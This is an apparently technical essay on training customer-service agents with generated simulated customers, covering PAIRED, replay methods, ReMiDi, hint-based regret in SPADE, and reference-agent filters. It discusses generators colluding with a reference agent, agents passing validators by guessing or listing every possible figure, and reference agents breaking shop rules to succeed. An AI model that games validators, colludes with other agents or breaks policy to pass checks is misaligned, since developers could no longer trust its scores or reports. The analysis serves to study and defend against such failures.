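Running more conversations gives a more precise estimate of the gap between two agents, but even an exact gap can mislead. The gap separates hard requests from impossible ones only if both agents serve the same customer. It helps training only if the learner can make some progress with the customers that produce it. If the benchmark agent already knows what the customer is hiding, no amount of training lets the learner close the gap. Researchers have found these problems with robots, racing cars and mazes, so we can only infer that they also arise with simulated customers.

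### A generator that recognises the reference agent

PAIRED rewards the generator and the reference agent for the same gap. This is safe while both agents get an identical task, because an impossible task then earns nothing. Suppose the generator can instead give the reference agent one task, $\theta_A$, and the learner another, $\theta_P$. Its reward becomes

$$U^{\theta_A}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta_P}(\pi^P)$$

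which is highest when the reference agent's task is trivial and the learner's is impossible. With the invented success rates, a user model that plays A to the reference agent and C to the learner earns 0.95, while playing B to both earns 0.50. The impossible customer is now 0.45 ahead of B. Under the plain reward for failure, it was only 0.30 ahead.

*AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, reports that Dennis and colleagues ran into this kind of collusion. They tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, with a generator that could change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving, but training did not work. The generator appeared to tell the two agents apart, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the learner while making the task easier for the reference agent. The researchers never fully worked out how. The two agents may have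 begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state revealed which agent was controlling it. The reference agent might even have learned to return to states that the generator could recognise.

Dennis and colleagues did not report this run in their 2020 paper. In the robot experiment they did report, the problem could not arise, because the generator saw only the current time step and could not tell which agent was controlling the robot. That restriction looks like a fix for the problem, although the paper gives no reason for it. The anecdote appeared six years later and includes no measurements. It is reasonable evidence that the incentive to collude can spoil training, but the explanation of how the generator colluded remains a guess.

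There is more opportunity for collusion in a conversation. A simulated customer could collude with the reference agent if it composes its replies as the conversation proceeds, if it is trained to widen the gap, and if the two agents' messages differ in some way. They almost certainly will differ, for example in their greeting, length or first question. The reference agent doesn't need to do anything at the start. But if it is still training, it gets more reward whenever the customer recognises it, so training strengthens whatever habit identifies it. This is true even if the reference agent trains on the ordinary task reward, because an easier customer raises that reward too. A habit such as starting every conversation with the same odd phrase doesn't lower the agent's score, because the validator checks only the database and a few figures.

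Fixing the customer's instructions in advance and freezing the model that acts them out removes most of this freedom, but the instructions can still contain conditions. A generator could write a customer who gives the order number only to an agent that opens with "Good afternoon". If only the reference agent does so, the gap is as large as if the customer had recognised that agent. The formal definition of solvability doesn't exclude this customer, because an agent that always says "Good afternoon" would succeed every time. Customer B's behaviour is also conditional, but a competent agent has a reason to ask B for the order number and no reason to prefer one greeting to another. The developer therefore has to restrict the conditions that a generator may write, for instance to whether the agent asks about facts that the request depends on.

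Flexible regret, which uses whichever agent did better as the reference, doesn't remove the incentive either. The generator's reward is half the difference between the two agents' scores, whichever agent does better, so it can increase its reward by making either one fail. A developer could also pass both agents' messages through the same paraphrasing model before the customer reads them. This would hide differences in greetings and length, but not in the order in which the agents ask their questions.

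### A learner that falls behind

Even when both agents get identical tasks, the learner may be unable to learn from them. In the car-racing game that Mediratta and colleagues studied, the two agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same tracks, but only the reference agent did well. The learner never recovered from the first tracks, even after the tracks became much simpler at about two million steps. Regret stayed high, so a developer who watched only regret could wrongly conclude that the generator was supplying useful hard tasks.

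Language-model agents trained with GRPO could get stuck in a similar way, because GRPO compares each conversation's reward with the average of its group. Suppose the reference agent satisfies some customer 95 per cent of the time and the learner 2 per cent. The regret is 0.93, compared with 0.50 for B. But in a group of eight conversations, the learner fails all eight about 85 per cent of the time. Every reward in such a group equals the average, so the learner learns nothing from it. The generator would earn more reward for this customer than for B, even though B produces such a group only about 6 per cent of the time and is more useful for training.

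Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first gave both agents and the generator an entropy bonus, which rewards a network for keeping its choices varied. The second added imitation, so that at regular intervals training also pushed the learner's action probabilities towards those of the reference agent. In a two-way version, the reference agent also imitated the learner. The researchers tested the drivers on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, with ten training runs per method. They also trained agents on mazes with 25 walls and tested them on 12 harder mazes, with five runs per method.

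| Version of PAIRED | Racing, mean return | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 24% |
| Learner imitates | 129 | 18% |
| Both agents imitate | 220 | 18% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% |
| Entropy bonus, learner imitates | 386 | 59% |
| Entropy bonus, both agents imitate | 641 | 39% |

The entropy bonus helped in both settings. Imitation alone helped a little in racing and not at all in the mazes. When combined with the bonus, two-way imitation was best for racing and one-way for these mazes. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the two agents were about equally good in sparse mazes, so the reference agent had nothing to gain by copying the learner. In a second set of mazes, with up to 60 walls, the entropy bonus without imitation did best of the six, at 52 per cent. These results support encouraging variety, but they don't show which kind of imitation a developer of simulated customers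 should use.

With language models, imitation could mean training the learner on the reference agent's successful conversations. This might also make collusion harder, because the learner would pick up the phrases that identify the reference agent. But it would also copy any bad habits, such as exchanging items on someone else's account, unless the validator rejects those conversations.

In *CLUTR*, Azad, Gur and colleagues (2022) changed the generator instead. A PAIRED generator has to learn what a sensible track looks like and which tracks produce a gap at the same time. They separated the two jobs by first training an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on a million random tracks. The generator then chose a point in the compressed space, and the frozen autoencoder turned that point into a track. This raised the mean return on the same 20 circuits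 from 26 to 276. Using regret to adjust the autoencoder as well reduced the result by 29 per cent. Azad and colleagues note that the design could also handle tasks written as sentences, which would include customer instructions, but they tested it only on tracks and mazes.

They also tried flexible regret, which raised PAIRED's return from 26 to 257 and CLUTR's from 276 to 468, with two million training steps instead of five million. Part of the gain may come from how they chose which agent to test. With flexible regret, they tested whichever agent had the higher average return at the end of training, while with ordinary regret they tested the designated learner even if it had fallen behind. The figure of 26 appears in both papers, but it probably comes from a single set of runs rather than two independent ones, because the scores match on every track after rounding.

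The size of the gap was a poor guide to training quality here. CLUTR's regret settled at a lower level than PAIRED's, although its agents drove better on the test tracks. Azad and colleagues point out that the two agents differ only in their random starting weights, so a large gap may reflect a quirk of one of them. With a simulated customer, for example, the learner could happen to misread a particular product name. The request would be solvable and the learner's failure real, but learning to handle that name might help little with other customers.

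### Replaying tasks without a second agent

A developer can avoid collusion and the race between two agents by not using a second agent. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2021 with Robust PLR (prioritized level replay), which Azad's and Mediratta's teams both used for comparison. The program creates random tasks, runs the learner on them without training it, and keeps the tasks with the highest scores. It trains the learner only when replaying tasks from that collection.

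The score is a stand-in for regret. It comes from the learner's value network, which predicts how much reward is still to come. As Mediratta and colleagues write it,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\Big)$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the prediction error at step $k$, which is positive if the outcome was better than predicted. The factors $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the weight of later steps. A task scores highly if the learner sometimes does better on it than the network predicted, which suggests room for improvement.

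On the Formula One circuits, Azad and colleagues report a mean return of 531 for Robust PLR and 404 for an earlier version that also trained on tasks when they first appeared. Training on random tracks gave 342, and REPAIRED, which combines replay with a PAIRED generator, got 295. In that comparison, random tracks beat every method with a trained generator except CLUTR with flexible regret. Mediratta and colleagues later got 641 with their best version of PAIRED, so a trained generator can compete, but only after considerable modification.

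In theory, Robust PLR offers the same protection as PAIRED. According to Azad and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues showed that if the scores are based on regret, the learner plays a minimax regret policy at equilibrium. But as with PAIRED, the program only estimates regret, and training may never reach an equilibrium. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that flexible regret gives up the minimax regret guarantee because it changes the game between the generator and the agents.

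The racing scores can't measure how close any method came to the guarantee. Minimax regret limits the largest regret over the tasks that the generator can produce, but the scores are average returns on Formula One circuits, which the generator can't reproduce with 12 control points. The results for single circuits come a little closer to testing the worst case. Both Robust PLR and the best version of PAIRED had their lowest score on the Chinese circuit, at 228 and 512 respectively. The difference between the two methods is much larger there than on average.

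Replay offers no protection against customer D, who has a secret colour. Suppose that later steps keep their full weight, that the only reward is the validator's 1 or 0 at the end, and that the value network predicts the learner's success rate $p$ until then. The learner does better than predicted by $1-p$ in a fraction $p$ of conversations, so the expected score is $p(1-p)$. The five customers then score as follows:

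- D: 0.25, the highest possible
- B: 0.21
- A: 0.09
- C and E: 0

C and E correctly drop out because the learner never succeeds with them. B's score briefly equals D's when the learner's success rate with B reaches 0.5, then falls to 0.16 when that rate reaches 0.8. D's score stays at 0.25, so the program keeps replaying D even though the learner has nothing left to learn from that customer.

### Regret that no training removes

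In the comparison of two ordinary agents, D had an exact regret of zero because both agents had to guess. Strict regret gives a different result because it compares the learner with the best policy for each task. Suppose D is two customers who behave identically, but one accepts only black and the other only blue. Always proposing black satisfies the first customer every time, and always proposing blue satisfies the second, so the best return for each is 1.

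The learner can't tell them apart. If it proposes black with probability $q$, its regrets are

$$\text{Regret}_{\text{black}} = 1 - q, \qquad \text{Regret}_{\text{blue}} = q$$

The two customers' regrets average 0.5 for any $q$, so the larger is at least 0.5. The learner minimises the larger regret by choosing the colours equally often, which leaves each customer with a regret of 0.5 that more training can't reduce.

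By the same argument, the strict regret with $N$ possible colours is $1 - 1/N$. A customer with ten secret options has a strict regret of 0.9, so the score rises as the request becomes less fair. C keeps its score of zero only because the benchmark must follow the shop's rules, which require the customer to identify themselves. If the benchmark were an agent that already knew C's email address and order number, and the validator checked only the database, C's regret would be close to 1.

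This weakens the minimax regret guarantee. Suppose the best possible agent satisfies B 80 per cent of the time, as the reference agent does. The learner's regret on B is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, the same as on D. As soon as the learner improves on B, D has the higher regret, so a generator that maximises regret switches to D and stays there, even if the learner still does worse than the reference agent on B. No policy can get its largest regret below 0.5, so the learner in the table already satisfies the minimax regret rule even though it fails B 70 per cent of the time.

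Comparing the averages of two equally informed agents avoids this problem, but using a reference agent that knows the colour in advance reintroduces it. A stronger reference agent makes it easier to identify requests that are difficult but fair. However, its strength must not come from information that no agent could get from the customer.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) calls this problem regret stagnation. Its example has two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side, so guessing gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1. The agent can also learn to solve ordinary mazes, but the reward there is only 0.9, so their regret can't exceed 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore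 ends up presenting only the T-mazes, each half the time. The agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze, even though one policy could do as well as possible on both kinds.

### Keeping the guess and training on the rest

Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in stages. The first stage is ordinary minimax regret training, which produces a policy $\pi$ and a set of tasks $\Theta'$ that the generator uses at equilibrium. The next stage removes those tasks from the generator's choices. The agent has to keep its existing behaviour in any situation that could arise on the removed tasks, but can change it everywhere else. With $\tau$ for everything the agent has seen and done so far, and $\mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta')$ for the histories that can occur when $\pi$ attempts the removed tasks, the new policy is

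$$\pi'(a \mid \tau) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid \tau) & \text{if } \tau \in \mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta') \\ \bar{\pi}(a \mid \tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where training is free to choose $\bar{\pi}$. The generator again looks for the highest regret, this time among the remaining tasks. The stages continue until the generators have used every task.

They prove that the policy keeps its minimax regret guarantee throughout. Its regret on the removed tasks stays the same, and its largest regret on the remaining tasks never increases from one stage to the next. The final policy also acts consistently with a perfect Bayesian policy, which updates its beliefs from its observations and chooses the best action given those beliefs.

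For the headphones, the first stage would teach the learner to choose D's colour at random. The second would remove both versions of D and leave B with the highest regret, so the learner could work on asking for the order number and checking the stock.

The method can also preserve a bad habit. Suppose B and D begin with the same message and give the same details when asked. In the first stage, the learner might start proposing a colour before checking the stock, which makes no difference with D. The second stage can't change that behaviour, because the conversation up to that point could have been with D, so the learner would go on failing B. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that the policy is the best only among those that keep the earlier behaviour, and that a policy without that restriction might have a lower worst-case regret on the remaining tasks.

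Their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), trains a new policy and a new generator for each stage and keeps the old ones. It discards any attempt whose history could have come from an earlier stage. Beukman and colleagues report that ordinary training on the tasks with maximum regret stalled early, while ReMiDi continued to learn. ReMiDi did significantly better than ordinary training in settings where much of the regret was irreducible. They present the algorithm as a proof of concept and say that continuing until every task has appeared is infeasible in practice.

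Simulated customers would make it harder still, because the algorithm has to determine whether a conversation could have occurred with an earlier customer. In a small maze, the program can compare the agent's observations exactly. But a language model that samples its replies without restriction gives almost any sentence some small probability, so nearly every conversation could in principle have been with D. Applied literally, the rule would freeze almost all of the learner's behaviour. Requiring an exact match with a recorded conversation would freeze almost nothing. A developer would need a threshold for when two conversations are similar enough, and the proofs don't cover that approximation.

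A simpler option is to treat customers who look the same as a single task. If the program draws D's colour at random for each conversation, the best possible agent succeeds half the time and D's regret is zero. The developer has to know which facts the customer will never reveal. If the instructions list those facts separately, the program can change them between attempts without changing anything the agent can observe. A reference agent that succeeded only because it always proposed black would then fail about half the time, while its results with B would stay the same.

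## Measuring the gap with a hint instead of a second agent

The generator can collude with a reference agent, which also has to train alongside the learner. To avoid both problems, a developer can compare two copies of the learner, one that attempts the task as usual and one that gets a *hint*, extra information meant to make the task easier. If the copy with the hint does better, the learner may be able to master the task with more practice. *SPADE*, published in August 2026, uses this difference to train a language model that writes practice tasks. The copy with the hint stands in for the best possible policy.

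### Writing, hinting and playing

In *SPADE*, a single language model plays two roles, with a different system prompt for each. The *designer* writes practice environments as Python programs, and the *agent* tries to solve them within 25 turns. Most of the experiments use games. In one game, the agent takes a simulated gas through a cycle of heating and cooling and calculates the change in entropy.

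Each cycle of training goes as follows:

1. The designer reads a document sampled from a collection of 15,000, together with some earlier environments that had high regret, and writes a new program.
2. The training program runs each environment for a few steps and discards any that crash.
3. In a separate call, the model reads the environment's source code and writes a hint of a few sentences. The prompt asks for the main insight or strategy but forbids the exact answer.
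4. The agent plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
5. The training program rewards the designer for the difference between the two averages. The agent goes on practising without the hint, and it learns only from the plays without one.

For an environment $e$ with hint $h$, and with $\bar r_A$ for the agent's average return, the designer's basic reward is

$$r_D(e) = \bar r_A(e \mid h) - \bar r_A(e)$$

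The researchers call this *hint-based regret* and distinguish three cases:

- If the gap is large, the agent can solve the environment with help but not yet alone, so it is worth practising on.
- If the gap is small and both averages are high, the agent has already mastered the environment.
- If the gap is small and both averages are low, the environment is out of reach even with help.

A hint can give away a lot without stating the exact answer. In one game, the hint contained nearly the whole pattern of measurements the agent needed, and the agent's average return rose from 0 to 1. In another, the hint narrowed the range of settings to search, which the agent would otherwise have had to narrow through failed attempts, and the average return rose from 0.30 to 0.65.

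A hint can't lower the expected return of an agent that uses it optimally. A real model can use a hint badly and do worse, so the training program counts a negative gap as zero.

It also combines the gap with a reward for suitable difficulty. Let $w$ be the agent's success rate without the hint. The designer then receives

$$0.4 \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{\max(0, r_D)}{0.15}\Big) + 0.6 \cdot b(w)$$

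where $b(w)$ is 1 if the agent succeeds between 40 and 60 per cent of the time and falls in a straight line to 0 at 15 and 85 per cent. The cap of 1 follows from the paper's description of the regret term as scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.15 therefore earns as much as a gap of 0.9, and the difficulty term carries more weight than the hint.

As with two agents, flooring the gap at zero means the designer can be rewarded for chance differences. Suppose each play either succeeds or fails, the agent succeeds half the time, and the hint is useless. With 16 plays with the hint and 16 without, the floored gap still averages 0.07. After the scaling and the cap, the designer gets about a third of the full regret reward.

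### The assumptions behind the equilibrium result

An appendix to *SPADE* analyses an idealised version of this game, in which the designer's payoff is the plain gap, without the difficulty term. Write $R_\pi(e)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ without the hint, $R^h_\pi(e)$ for its return with the hint, and $R^*(e)$ for the best return without a hint that any policy within the training budget can reach. The result needs three assumptions:

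- **Sound generation.** The designer produces only valid environments that run.
- **Articulated hints.** With the hint, every policy does exactly as well as the best policy does without it, so $R^h_\pi(e) = R^*(e)$.
- **Internalisability.** For every policy, there is another policy within the budget that does as well without hints, on every environment, as the original does with them.

Under these assumptions, at any pure Nash equilibrium the agent plays optimally in every valid environment, even without a hint. If hints always lift the agent to $R^*(e)$, the gap equals the true regret. Internalisability guarantees that some policy has no regret anywhere, so an agent that can't improve must have no regret on the environments the designer uses. If a gap remained on any other environment, the designer would gain by switching to it, which contradicts equilibrium.

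The assumption about hints is very strong because it requires even an untrained agent to play perfectly after reading the hint. Internalisability is doubtful too. *Cooperative Self-Improvement*, a Stanford student project, used hints to generate training data for symbolic reasoning and reports an accuracy of 0.668 with hints and 0.42 without. One course project is weak evidence, and a better training method might have closed the gap, but success with a hint need not carry over to tasks without one.

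Customer D, who accepts only one of two colours and won't say which, violates the assumptions however the developer sets up the task. If the program draws the colour afresh for each conversation, no policy can score above 0.5 without a hint. A hint that names the colour raises the return to 1, which is above $R^*(e)$, so the hints aren't articulated in the required sense. If the black and blue versions are separate environments, each has a policy that scores 1, and a hint that names the colour can satisfy that assumption. But no single policy scores 1 on both without a hint, so internalisability fails.

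The proof also treats the hint for each environment as fixed, so the designer can choose a different environment but can't choose a more revealing hint.

### Users who follow a script

The tool-use version comes closest to simulated customers. The designer writes simulated tools, a database the tools can change, and three to five user instructions, each with a check on the database. The agent sees one instruction at a time. When a tool call satisfies the current check, the program appends the next instruction to the tool's output. The agent earns the reward only if it completes every instruction.

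In one generated environment, a bank customer asks the agent to list the accounts, check a balance, move $1,000 from savings to checking, pay an invoice and block a lost card. The simulated users' messages are scripted rather than generated by a model, so the users can't answer questions, refuse to answer, or change their behaviour in response to the agent. The designer can write harder instructions or create a more awkward database, but it can't learn to make a customer evasive. The experiments therefore don't test hint-based regret on adversarial users.

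The designer's prompt requires every value that a check depends on to appear in an instruction or a tool result, which rules out customers like C. A judging model then screens for impossible environments. In some tasks, the user leaves out a value the agent has to look up, such as the number of the most recent order when asking to cancel it. Others include a request that none of the tools can satisfy, which the agent has to decline with a tool provided for that purpose. These requests are a fairer version of customer E because the check expects a refusal.

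The checks still miss some errors. The bank customer asks the agent to pay the invoice from the checking account, but the check tests only whether the agent paid the invoice, so an agent that used the wrong account would pass.

In this version, the hint is a plan, such as looking up a record, updating it and then reconciling the result. The agent still has to find the account numbers and other details by calling tools.

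### Results with games and tools

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. They tested the game-trained models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, none of which appeared in training. For the largest model, the averages were as follows:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full method, with regret and difficulty | 58.3 |
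| Designer rewarded by recent average success | 55.9 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Designer not trained, no memory of earlier games | 40.5 |

The full method gained 8.1 points, against 5.7 for the reward based on recent average success. That reward needs no hint. It measures how far the agent's average return on a game lies from a slow-moving average $\mu$ for the same kind of skill:

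$$\rho(e) = \big|\bar r_A(e) - \mu\big|$$

The distance has no sign, so an impossible game can score as highly as a trivial one. For the five headphone customers, with $\mu$ set to the learner's average of 0.34, A scores 0.56, C and E score 0.34, and D scores 0.16. B, the customer most worth practising on, scores lowest at 0.04.

The comparison is therefore between a mixed reward and a weak alternative. The researchers did not report a run with the difficulty term alone, so the extra 2.4 points could come from the hint, the target band or both. Each figure also comes from the checkpoint with the best average on those same eight benchmarks.

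The smaller models' results give some reason to doubt that the hint was essential. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the average regret estimate fell below zero for long stretches, and it stayed positive only for the largest model. Yet the smaller models gained 5.2 and 5.7 points. Some individual games may have had positive gaps while the average was negative, but the difficulty term probably accounted for much of their improvement.

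The researchers also counted games as learnable if the agent won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. For the largest model, the learnable share of the environment budget was 16 per cent at the start and midway, and about a third near the end. The rest went to games that were too easy, too hard or invalid. A judging model rated 97 to 98 per cent of the games well posed throughout. Customer D, with a 50 per cent win rate, would also count as learnable.

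In the tool-use version, the largest model gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent and 5.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, two tests of tool use. On τ²-bench, where the agent serves simulated customers, it gained 3.6. The researchers attribute the difference to how closely each benchmark resembles the generated environments. They compared the two designer rewards only on games, so the tool-use gains are even weaker evidence of what the hint contributed.

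### A quarter more plays, or an eighth

The learner practises on each set of games for four training steps, playing each game 16 times per step, or 64 times in total without the hint. Another 16 plays with the hint add 25 per cent to the number of plays. Tool-use environments take more work to write, so the researchers kept each set for eight steps, and the 16 plays with the hint add 12.5 per cent to the 128 without it. A reference agent that makes as many attempts as the learner would add 100 per cent.

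The extra computation may be somewhat lower than these percentages, because the agent doesn't train on the hinted plays. Writing the hint takes one more model call per environment. With simulated customers, each hinted play would also need a model to write the customer's replies.

Measuring the gap with a hint takes little extra computation only if the agent practices for a long time in the same environment. A developer who only wants to decide whether to keep a customer must run 16 conversations with the hint and 16 without it. If the agent succeeds about half the time in both sets, the difference between the two success rates has a standard deviation of 0.18, more than the 0.15 gap that earns full marks in the reward.

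### Hints that reveal the customer's secrets

If the hint names D's colour, D looks like a fair customer, because the hint creates a gap that no practice can close. A reference agent that knew the colour would create the same kind of gap.

A gap of this kind measures the value of the missing fact. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents obtain information from people, defines a regret for each fact that only the person holds. In an example about blending syrups, a changed glucose price lowers the best possible profit but leaves the best blend the same. An agent that doesn't know the price can still choose the best blend, so the regret for that fact is 0. A changed maltose price alters the best blend, and the regret for that fact is 0.093. Both figures assume the agent knows all the other hidden facts.

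Because a fact's value depends on what else the agent knows, a developer has to judge a hint as a whole. An agent that already has customer C's email address gains nothing from C's order number, because it can look up the orders. An agent that already has the order number gains nothing from the email address, at least if the validator checks only the database. A developer who tested each fact while assuming the agent had the other would find both harmless, even though a hint containing both makes C's impossible request succeed.

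The next table compares two kinds of hint, again with invented success rates. The first gives advice on method, telling the agent to ask for the order number and check the stock before settling on a colour. It raises the learner's success rates to those of the reference agent in the earlier tables. The second contains the customer's secrets and raises success to 95 per cent for everyone except E, whose request still breaks the rules. The mixed reward follows the formula used in training.

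| Customer | Gap with advice | Mixed reward | Gap with secrets | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| B | **0.50** | **0.76** | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| C | 0 | 0 | **0.95** | 0.40 |
| D | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | **1.00** |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the hint gives advice on method, B scores highest under both rewards. When the hint contains secrets, C scores highest under the plain gap, and D scores highest under the mixed reward, with the maximum possible score. D scores 0.60 under the mixed reward even when the hint is harmless, because its success rate lies in the middle of the target band. Once the learner succeeds with B more than about 70 per cent of the time, D gives the designer a higher reward than B does, even with a harmless hint.

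Training could make such leaks more common. The designer gets a higher reward when the agent does badly alone and well with the hint, so it can gain by moving information out of the task and into the hint. The share of *SPADE*'s physics games that printed the governing formula in the opening text fell from 25 to 5 per cent during training. The researchers treat this as a sign of harder games, reasonably, since an agent can often work out a formula from measurements. But a generator of simulated customers trained with the same reward might learn to withhold an order number, which an agent has no way to work out.

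### What a hint may contain

*Le Critique* (2026) lists privileged information that a training program may have, including correct answers, the validator's criteria and hidden states. Its method gives this information only to the value network, where it makes the predicted return more accurate without telling the agent what to do. If a hint contains this information, the agent can succeed in ways that the learner could never reproduce.

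For a simulated customer, the safest hint describes how to proceed and leaves the agent to find the facts:

- It may explain the shop's policy and what each tool does.
- It may say which questions to ask, and in what order, but not give the answers.
- It may say which record to read, but not what the record contains.
- It may not include anything that the customer would refuse to disclose.
- It may not describe the validator's checks or the correct final database.
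- It may not suggest an action that the policy forbids.

The hint should leave out even the answers that the customer would give on request, because an agent that starts with those answers saves several turns. If a customer gives one fact per message and uses up all 30 actions, the hinted agent could finish in time when no ordinary agent could.

The last two rules matter for customer E. A hint writer that has read the source code may tell the agent to make the forbidden exchange, which brings the gap close to 1. The validator therefore has to check for rule violations, as it would with a rule-breaking reference agent.

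A prompt that bans "the exact answer" is unlikely to enforce all these rules, because a model that has seen the secrets may reveal them indirectly. Hiding the secrets from the hint writer is safer. The developer can give the hint writer the policy, the tools and a list that names the facts the customer will disclose if asked but omits their values.

Drawing the secrets after the model has written the hint gives further protection. *SPADE* does this for values that the program draws at the start of a play, because the model writes the hint from the source code and each play then starts from its own random seed. The hint can still contain values written into the code, such as the account and invoice numbers in the bank environment. Drawing D's colour separately for each conversation would make D's gap disappear, just as it exposes a reference agent that always proposes black.

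These restrictions make hints weaker, so, as with a weak reference agent, a gap of zero doesn't prove that a request is impossible.

A positive gap doesn't prove solvability either. A hint that raises success from 5 to 20 per cent earns the full regret reward, but perhaps no agent can satisfy the request reliably. The hinted agent's success rate is more informative. If the hint contains only permitted advice and the secrets are drawn afresh, the learner with the hint in its prompt is an agent that sees only what it is allowed to see. A true success rate of 75 per cent or more would then show that the request meets a threshold of 0.75. With 16 conversations, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.11 near that threshold, so a developer would need more conversations to settle a close case.

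## Checking requests with a reference agent or a target success rate

A developer can also check a success rate directly, without the comparison, usually by filtering requests. A fixed reference agent attempts each proposed request $k$ times, and the developer keeps the request only if the agent succeeds at least $m$ times. Because the reference agent doesn't train, it can't learn to signal to the generator, but the generator may still learn to exploit patterns in the agent's behavior.

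*SearchArt* (2026) applies the most lenient version, $m = 1$, to difficult questions for search agents. A stronger model attempts each question several times, and the pipeline keeps the question if at least one answer matches the expected one. Otherwise, it discards the question, which might be faulty rather than hard. The successful attempts become candidate training data.

### How often the filter is wrong

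If the attempts are independent and the reference agent succeeds with probability $p$, the filter keeps the request with probability

$$\Pr(\text{keep}) = \sum_{i=m}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{k-i}$$

For $m = 1$ this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose an ideal agent could satisfy some customer reliably, but the reference agent succeeds only one time in ten. With eight attempts, the filter wrongly rejects the request with probability $0.9^8 = 0.43$. Bringing that below 5 per cent takes 29 attempts, and in general it takes about $3/p$.

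The developer can stop at the first success, so customer B, whom the reference agent satisfies 80 per cent of the time, needs only 1.25 attempts on average. Customer C, who never identifies the order, needs all 29. An adversarial generator that proposes many impossible requests therefore also makes the filter take a lot of compute.

The lenient rule is almost useless against customer D, who accepts only one of two colours and won't say which. Requiring more successes helps, as the chances of keeping each request show:

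| Successes required | Fair request, reference rate 0.1 | D, rate 0.5 | B, rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 57% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.4% | 31% | 82% |
| 6 of 8 | under 0.1% | 14% | 80% |
| 12 of 16 | under 0.1% | 4% | 80% |
| 11 of 16 | under 0.1% | 11% | 92% |

Extra attempts make D rarer but barely change the result for B, whose rate is just above the cut-off of three in four. A slightly lower cut-off keeps most B customers but also lets in more D customers. No strict rule keeps the fair request in the first column, because the reference agent isn't good enough to show that it is fair.

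The share of bad requests among those the developer keeps depends on both these percentages and what the generator proposes. If it proposes ten D customers for every B customer, the rule of three in four keeps about 3.1 D customers for every 0.8 B customers, so 79 per cent of the accepted requests are unsolvable.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a coding test in which an agent built on a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, attempted 128 software repairs eight times each. It solved 10 every time, had mixed results on 35 and never solved the other 83, although Nguyen had already confirmed that each task had a known repair that passed the tests. A filter that used this agent and required at least one success in eight attempts would therefore have discarded 65 per cent of the tasks, all of them solvable. Bad luck explains little of this, since an agent with a one-in-five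 chance of success on each attempt would have left only about 21 tasks unsolved. Most of the 83 were probably beyond this agent for any practical number of attempts.

The developer must also decide what reward the generator gets for a rejected request. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), which studies a model that writes problems and another that solves them, describes the filter as a gate that decides which problems enter training. A gate protects the learner, but it doesn't necessarily correct the generator. Under the plain reward for failure, B earns −0.3, so if a rejected request earns 0, C still earns more than B.

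One remedy is to pay the generator the learner's failure rate on accepted requests and nothing on rejected ones. With the rule of three in four and the invented success rates, the expected payments are:

- B: 0.82 × 0.7 = 0.57
- D: 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.16
- A: 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.10
- C and E: 0

B ranks first until the learner satisfies it about 81 per cent of the time, by which point the learner has caught up with the reference agent. Under the regret estimate based on the best of four attempts, D overtook B when the learner's success rate on B was only 56 per cent.

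### What a pass leaves open

A pass shows only that the reference agent reached a final state the validator accepts. The agent may have guessed, as with D, or exploited the validator. For example, τ-bench searches the agent's messages for the figures the customer wanted, so an agent could pass this check by listing the savings for every possible combination of returns, without knowing which one the customer meant.

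The reference agent may instead have broken the shop's rules, which is the only way to satisfy customer E. If it does so every time and the learner never does, the generator scores 1.0 for E, compared with 0.57 for B.

*Meta-Task* (2026) generates tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal. After keeping only the runs that pass all the tests, it also has a model check each full run for undesirable behaviour. The researchers chose to review runs because a model that judged code without seeing it executed raised false alarms and missed real problems. The judge is the same model that produced the runs, with reasoning mode switched on, so the two may share blind spots.

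For E, the judge would need the shop's policy and the name of the account's owner. The developer should also count only clean passes towards $m$. Otherwise the review removes the offending conversation but keeps the request that led to it.

*CLI-Universe* (2026), another generator of terminal tasks, keeps a task only if an attempt with a hint succeeds and an attempt without it fails. This selects for difficulty as well as solvability, but which tasks are kept depends on the hint. With the invented rates from the previous section, a hint that gives advice on method results in a 56 per cent chance of keeping customer B, 25 per cent for D and zero for C. If the hint instead contains the customer's secrets, the chances are 95 per cent for C, 67 per cent for B and 48 per cent for D.

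A validator can also fail a correct solution. *CLI-Universe*, which has a model write the tests, checks this approach with new tests for tasks from an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2. The official solutions passed on 91 per cent of the sampled tasks. On the other 9 per cent, a reference agent that found the official solution would have failed, and the filter would have counted this as a fault in the task or the agent, not the tests.

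### When the learner overtakes the reference

A fixed reference agent also limits how difficult the learner's requests can be. Suppose the learner has become much better than the reference agent, and the generator proposes a harder customer. The learner satisfies this customer 60 per cent of the time, and the reference agent 20 per cent. The customer would be excellent practice, but the rule of three in four keeps it less than 3 per cent of the time. The learner therefore runs out of useful requests while it can still improve.

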